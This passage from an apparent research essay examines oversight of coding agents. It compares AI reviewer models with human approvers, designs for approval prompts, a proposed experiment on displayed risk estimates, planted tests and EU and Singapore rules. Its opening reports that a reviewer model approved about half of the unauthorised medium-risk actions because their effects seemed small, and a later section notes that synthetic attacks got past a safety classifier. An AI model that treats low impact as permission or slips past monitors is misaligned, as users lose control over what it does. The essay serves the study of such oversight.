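With the original requests, the reviewer mistakenly rated most actions as authorised. Once the limits were explicit, it recognised that nearly all were unauthorised, but it still approved about half of the medium-risk ones. In 15 of the 16 cases, its explanation included the point that the effects were small, limited or reversible. Better information about what the user wanted was therefore not enough, because the reviewer sometimes treated low impact as a substitute for permission.

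Separate ratings could still help a person decide about a denied action. Unlike a single score, "high risk, low authorisation" raises a question the user can answer, which is whether they want the action done.

An early version of the reviewer returned a numerical score. *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* (charley-oai, 2026), which added the feature in March, defined the reviewer's output as a status with an optional risk score, risk level and reason, but no authorisation rating. A code comment in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* describes the level as a "coarse risk label paired with the numeric `risk_score`".

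By 10 April, Guardian's output had an authorisation rating but no risk score, according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*. A post on the same blog a day later, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), still mentions a risk score, so the date of the change is uncertain. Yang and colleagues, who tested a much later version, describe only the two ratings. None of these sources explains the change. OpenAI removed a different feature, "command risk assessment", because of its "lukewarm reception during internal testing", according to *Removed experimental "command risk assessment" feature*.

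The published evaluations of both reviewers give error rates but don't say whether any probability of harm is calibrated. Claude Code's classifier may compute a score internally, since Yang and colleagues mention its approval thresholds. If so, Anthropic could calibrate those scores, though it would need far more than 52 harmful cases.

### Other ways to divide the decisions

Other designs ask people to decide different things at different times:

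| Design | What the person decides, and when | What they see about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether one action runs, just before it does | The command and a description, with no estimate |
| Auto mode | Limits beforehand, and requests after repeated blocks | No estimate |
| Auto-review | Limits beforehand, and whether to retry a denied action | Risk and authorisation labels, if the interface displays them |
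| Approval of a plan | Whether a series of steps goes ahead, before work starts | The plan, usually with no estimate |
| Standing rules | How to treat a type of command, in advance | No estimate |
| Reversible execution | Whether to keep the changes, afterwards | A record of what changed |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | Whether to allow a payment or message, just before it happens | The action, usually with no estimate |

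None of these designs comes with published calibration for a probability of harm.

Misunderstandings are easier to spot in a plan, but a plan to "delete merged branches older than 90 days" may not list the branches, and the agent can depart from it. *Hedwig* (2026) describes an agent that also adjusts how often it asks for plan approval. If a user has approved 95% of earlier requests, the agent infers that they want fewer questions and goes ahead with low-risk plans. It still stops for danger signs such as changes to security-sensitive files. However, frequent approval may mean the user has stopped reading. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's action prompts, so applying a similar rule to them could give the agent more freedom because its users were inattentive.

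Standing rules let people decide once instead of every time. In Codex, a rule specifies the first words of a command and what should happen when the agent tries to run it. The rule's author can also add a justification, which could later remind people why the rule exists. But authors can't foresee every circumstance, so people need to be able to change the rules. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner examined, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Commercial agents mostly did better, although Michael and Roesner found no way inside Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder from an old session.

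When an agent's actions can be undone, people can judge what happened instead of predicting it. YoloFS, which Wu and colleagues compared with Caper, gives the agent a summary of changes after every command, and a person could use that summary too. Undoing changes works for files on one machine, but not for a leaked password. A short delay before sending an email lets someone cancel it if they look at it in time.

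An agent that asks for approval only before payments or messages interrupts people much less often. This rule works like a threshold based on the type of action, without any estimate of probability. However, the agent asks about both a $3 parking fee and a $3,000 transfer, and not about deleting the only copy of someone's photos. A developer could set an amount above which payments need approval and add other irreversible actions to the list.

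Broader promises to ask about important actions depend on what counts as important. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode, it promised that the agent would ask before "actions of consequence" (quoted in Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). Michael and Roesner found that agent mode opened Gmail through its remote browser without asking, although the ordinary chatbot needed permission to use Gmail. They also saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, although they had set that tool to "Needs approval". Neither action sent a message, so a developer might call both inconsequential, but a user could reasonably expect to be asked.

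### The case for replacing most human approval

The best argument for reviewer models is that they can do better than people do in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions went on. Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent prompts lead users to switch protections off or write rules that allow almost anything. For these users, the realistic alternative to a reviewer model is no review.

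Mistaken blocks also waste less time when no person has to respond to them. OpenAI reports that after a denial, Codex finds another acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. If a needless block wastes one minute instead of the ten in the branch-deletion example, and a harmful deletion still loses 960 minutes, the break-even probability of harm falls from about 1% to 0.1%. A reviewer model can therefore reasonably block actions that a person should approve.

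Developers can also test a reviewer model on thousands of cases and improve it for all users at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that the classifier had missed. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested the classifier on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. It would be much harder to train human approvers to improve that much and to keep them at that level through hundreds of prompts.

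The case for letting models approve actions is strongest for routine work and for people who already approve nearly everything. Anthropic says its auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Reviewer models can also be misled, and a weakness in one model may affect every user of a product.

### The case for redesigning human oversight

Passi and Singh argue that approval buttons fail because people lack what they need to use them well. To step in effectively, an approver must know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, and be able to change its course. Developers often provide the button without this support, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. On this view, the low catch rate of Anthropic's testers is evidence that the prompts they saw were inadequate, and better prompts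 might raise it.

Fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows why it matters to see how an agent reached its answer. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speed of each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only by reviewing the agent's steps.

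A display that shows the few facts that could reveal a mistake is more useful than one that shows everything. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about where US presidents were born. By contrast, in another task at the laboratory, a researcher checked a plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, there was an error earlier in the analysis. An approval gate might similarly show a list of branches with the owner and last change date of each.

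In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that approvers who seldom do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that people approve without thinking. Better explanations from the agent won't fully solve this, because tired approvers may not read them.

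Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose remedies including breaks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that reveal when an approver has stopped paying attention. They also suggest that approvers should not benefit from the approval. That would be a big change for coding agents, whose approvers usually want the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

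Their position paper doesn't test these remedies on people approving agents' actions. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives more direct support, since people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompts included more information. But it doesn't show that better prompts would keep people attentive through a day of mostly harmless requests, or that people would do better than a reviewer model with the same information.

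The two cases conflict less if people and models make different decisions. A model can check hundreds of actions against stated limits without tiring, while the user knows best what those limits should be. Getting people to state them is difficult. In Yan's experiment, most of the rules that people wrote in advance just said "ask". An agent could instead list the branches it proposes to delete, with their owners, and ask the user to confirm the limits once, and the reviewer model would then enforce them. The user might also pay more attention to a risk estimate there than beside dozens of routine commands, because they would be making one considered decision about the whole job.

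## Testing whether a displayed estimate improves decisions

None of the studies so far varied a risk estimate while people approved an agent's actions. An experiment that did so could reuse most of the method from Anthropic's test with swapped prompts.

### Fifty requests and four displays

Researchers would randomly assign approvers to four groups. Everyone answers the same 50 requests from a coding agent, one of which is harmful, and only the display differs:

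| Group | Shown beside each request | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | Nothing | Baseline |
| Severity label | "Low", "medium" or "high" | Tests whether a simpler mark does as well |
| Calibrated probability | 0.5% or 8% | Tests whether the estimate helps |
| Miscalibrated probability | 0.05% or 0.8% | Tests whether the figures need to be right |

Using the calibrated figures from the earlier example, each person would see ten requests rated 8% and 40 rated 0.5%. For those ratings to be accurate, the one harmful request has to be among the ten rated 8% for 80% of people and among the 40 rated 0.5% for the other 20%. Researchers would have to recalibrate a scorer that was calibrated on ordinary work, where perhaps 0.1% of actions are harmful, because 2% are harmful in this experiment and its estimates would be about 20 times too low.

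The miscalibrated estimates are ten times too low, and both are below the 1% break-even point, but they rank the requests in the same order as the calibrated estimates. If the group shown these estimates does as well as the group shown calibrated ones, people are probably using only the ranking.

Both groups have to see the same number of requests, because otherwise filtering could explain the result. Suppose one group saw all 50 requests without estimates, and another saw only the ten rated 8%, with the estimate shown. The second group might catch more harmful actions because it had less to read, or because harmful requests were four times as common among those ten as in the full set. Researchers who also want to measure the effect of filtering could give half of each group only the ten high-rated requests.

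An agent normally responds to a veto by trying something else, so in a live session cautious approvers would see more requests. Replaying a recorded session shows every approver the same requests. Harm should be defined by facts about the test environment, such as the deletion of a file with no other copy, because Turan's simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were too risky. Approvers should also have something to lose, for example a bonus that shrinks a little after a needless veto and a lot after a harmful approval.

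### What to measure

The main measures are the share of harmful actions that people veto, the share of harmless actions they veto, and the time they take to decide. Researchers should record time separately for requests rated 0.5% and 8%. If the estimate makes people skim the 0.5% requests and study the 8% ones, the average time might not change.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people understood what they were approving. Comprehension rose from 57% with the short description to 82% with the fullest prompt, while reported workload rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale. If an estimate improved people's vetoes but not their comprehension, they would probably be relying on the estimate rather than on a better understanding of the action.

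Tests should separately measure how well people decide when the estimate misleads them. A 0.5% estimate isn't wrong just because one such action does harm, but it could still lead an approver to allow an action they would have correctly vetoed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to measure this without asking anyone to answer twice. It compares the decisions of people who saw advice with those of people who didn't, and divides the actual change by the largest change possible. For example, if 14% of people veto a harmful request without an estimate and 7% veto it when it is marked "0.5%", the estimate has removed half of the correct vetoes.

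Hossain and colleagues call for a similar test of their own display, using deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. They also suggest varying how common violations are.

### Better discrimination or more caution

Approvers can reach a higher catch rate by better distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, which raises *d′*, or by vetoing more readily, which lowers *c*. The table uses the earlier assumption that people without an estimate veto 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones.

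| | Harmful vetoed | Harmless vetoed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 13.6% | 3.0% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| Display A | 20% | 5.2% | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Display B | 20% | 3.0% | 1.04 | 1.36 |

Both displays raise the catch rate to 20%, but display A does so only by making people more cautious, and a brighter No button might work just as well. With the usual figures of 960 minutes lost to a harmful approval and 10 to a needless veto, display A saves time only if more than about 0.4% of requests are harmful. Display B saves time at any base rate, as long as it doesn't slow people down.

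In Hossain and colleagues' study, people discriminated better with the fullest prompt than with the short description (*d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.8). They were also readier to veto (*c* fell from about 0.75 to 0.19).

Recommendations from an AI may mostly change *c*. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, and others had one of four kinds of support from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In the three designs that included a recommendation, *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than without AI, meaning that people needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and cues about its uncertainty. Neither *d′* nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the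 change. People who knew more about the task had a higher *d′*, but their knowledge had no effect on *c*.

With one harmful request per person, researchers can't calculate a useful *d′* for each individual, because a catch rate of either 0% or 100% gives an infinite value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common correction, which replaces the catch rate with (hits + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of harmful actions. When *n* is 1, every catch rate becomes 25% or 75%, so the resulting *d′* mostly reflects the correction. Researchers should instead calculate *d′* from the rates for each group as a whole, though this somewhat understates the typical person's *d′* if people differ in how cautious they are.

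### Comparison with the scorer alone

Even a clear improvement might not justify asking a person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the most demanding standard for human oversight as synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In the proposed experiment, the scorer alone could simply veto everything rated above 1%. Each session has one harmful action, so the average losses are:

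| Who decides | Harmful vetoed | Harmless vetoed | Minutes lost per 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver without an estimate | 13.6% | 3% | 844 |
| Approver with display B | 20% | 3% | 783 |
| Scorer alone | 80% | 19% | 284 |

The estimate saves the approver 61 minutes, but letting the scorer decide would save another 499, not counting the time spent reading requests. To beat this scorer, an approver would have to follow most of its high estimates and correct some of its mistakes.

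Researchers should also test whether people and the scorer do better when they judge separately. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. Researchers can test this with the no-estimate group's decisions by having software veto any action that either the person or the scorer would veto. If people caught 13.6% of the harmful actions that the scorer rated 0.5%, adding their vetoes would save about 14 minutes per 50 requests, but reading the 40 low-rated requests for 21 seconds each would take about as long. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed. At that rate, adding the person's vetoes would lose about two minutes before counting reading time, because the needless vetoes would outweigh the extra catches.

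### How many people it would take

For two groups with catch rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a rise from 13.6% to 20%, researchers need 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.0041, or about 530 people per group. Four groups would need about 2,100 people, twice as many as Anthropic hired. If researchers compare each display with the baseline and correct for making three comparisons, they need about 710 people per group. Detecting a rise to 30% would take fewer than 100 people per group without that correction.

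Testing for harm from misleading estimates requires larger groups. In a group of 530, only about 106 people would see the harmful action rated 0.5%. Detecting a fall in their catch rate from 13.6% to 5% would take about 175 such people per group, so each group would need about 880 people in total.

Planting several harmful actions per person would reduce the number of participants needed. Yan got a clear result from 113 participants partly because each faced up to seven actions that went too far. With five planted actions and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers, about 230 people per group would be enough to detect the rise to 20%. But 10% of the requests would then be harmful, and people who had caught one might start looking for others, so one planted action is better for measuring how people handle rare harm.

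### Planted tests in everyday work

A single session can't show whether people still read the estimate after a month. Airports keep testing screeners on the job with threat image projection. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and tells them afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that screeners see threats more often because of these tests and get feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

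*Aviation Security*, a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a similar system in the United States, where managers check results monthly and screeners who score below a target must take remedial training. GAO also found that incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads had left gaps in the national database in every year it examined.

An approval gate could test approvers by occasionally replacing a real request with a harmful one that never runs. After the approver answers, the software would reveal the test and show the real request. A company could also keep randomly assigning whether the estimate is displayed, so that the tests continue the experiment under ordinary conditions.

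Test threats have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their airport's system. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the threat was badly placed in the image or because no terrorist would hide it that way (for example, a gun lying on top of a small purse). Screeners at the airport spotted 88% of the inserted threats, but they would probably find a smaller share of real ones. Those who spotted more inserted threats also tended to do better on a certification test, so the scores are more useful for comparing screeners than for measuring the share of real threats they catch.

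At an approval gate, a command to wipe a database in the middle of a spelling correction would be too obvious to be a good test. Adding a colleague's branch to a real deletion request would be better. Tests also take time, and approvers may resent them or dismiss a real warning as another test. Measuring an individual's catch rate is slow, too. An approver who gets one test per working day would need about five months to complete 100, and a measured catch rate of 20% would still have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

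Planted tests also raise the base rate of harm that approvers see. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful and the software adds 20 harmful tests per 1,000 real requests. Harmful requests then make up about 2% of what the approver sees. By the rule given earlier, the approver should veto a real request only if the evidence is about ten times as likely with a harmful action as with a harmless one. An approver who adapted fully to the higher rate would veto even if the evidence were only half as likely with a harmful action as with a harmless one, and would stop many harmless actions. Since people tend to be too reluctant to veto when harm is rare, a smaller shift toward vetoing could still help.

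The tests can also make a calibrated estimate look wrong. If 5 of 1,000 real requests rated 0.5% are harmful and the software adds 20 tests with the same rating, 25 of 1,020 requests, or about 2.5%, will seem harmful. An approver could reasonably conclude that the estimates are five times too low. Revealing each test immediately and explaining that the estimates cover only real requests would reduce the confusion.

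### What Singapore and the EU ask for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends showing approvers a risk figure and checking how they use it. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to keep approval requests short and include useful data, such as the action's risk or a confidence score, but doesn't ask for the score to be calibrated. For high-risk actions, it suggests that companies could require a written justification before the person approves or rejects.

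IMDA also recommends regular audits of human oversight. Companies can track how often people reject or change agents' actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from others'. A low rejection rate may mean people approve by reflex, and a short response time may mean they are tired or rely too much on the agent.

These figures are easy to collect but can mislead. In the 50-request example, people veto 3.2% of all requests without an estimate and 3.3% with display B, even though B raises their catch rate by almost half. Display A raises the overall veto rate to 5.5%, so an audit based on that rate would make A look far better than B. Speed is also ambiguous. With Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt, people decided faster than with a log of the same facts, but no less safely. Planted tests are more informative because the company knows the right answer.

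Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when those systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Many coding agents probably don't count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

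Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require suppliers to measure whether awareness of automation bias changes decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions alone don't prevent this bias, so approvers could still accept every low estimate after a supplier warns them about it.
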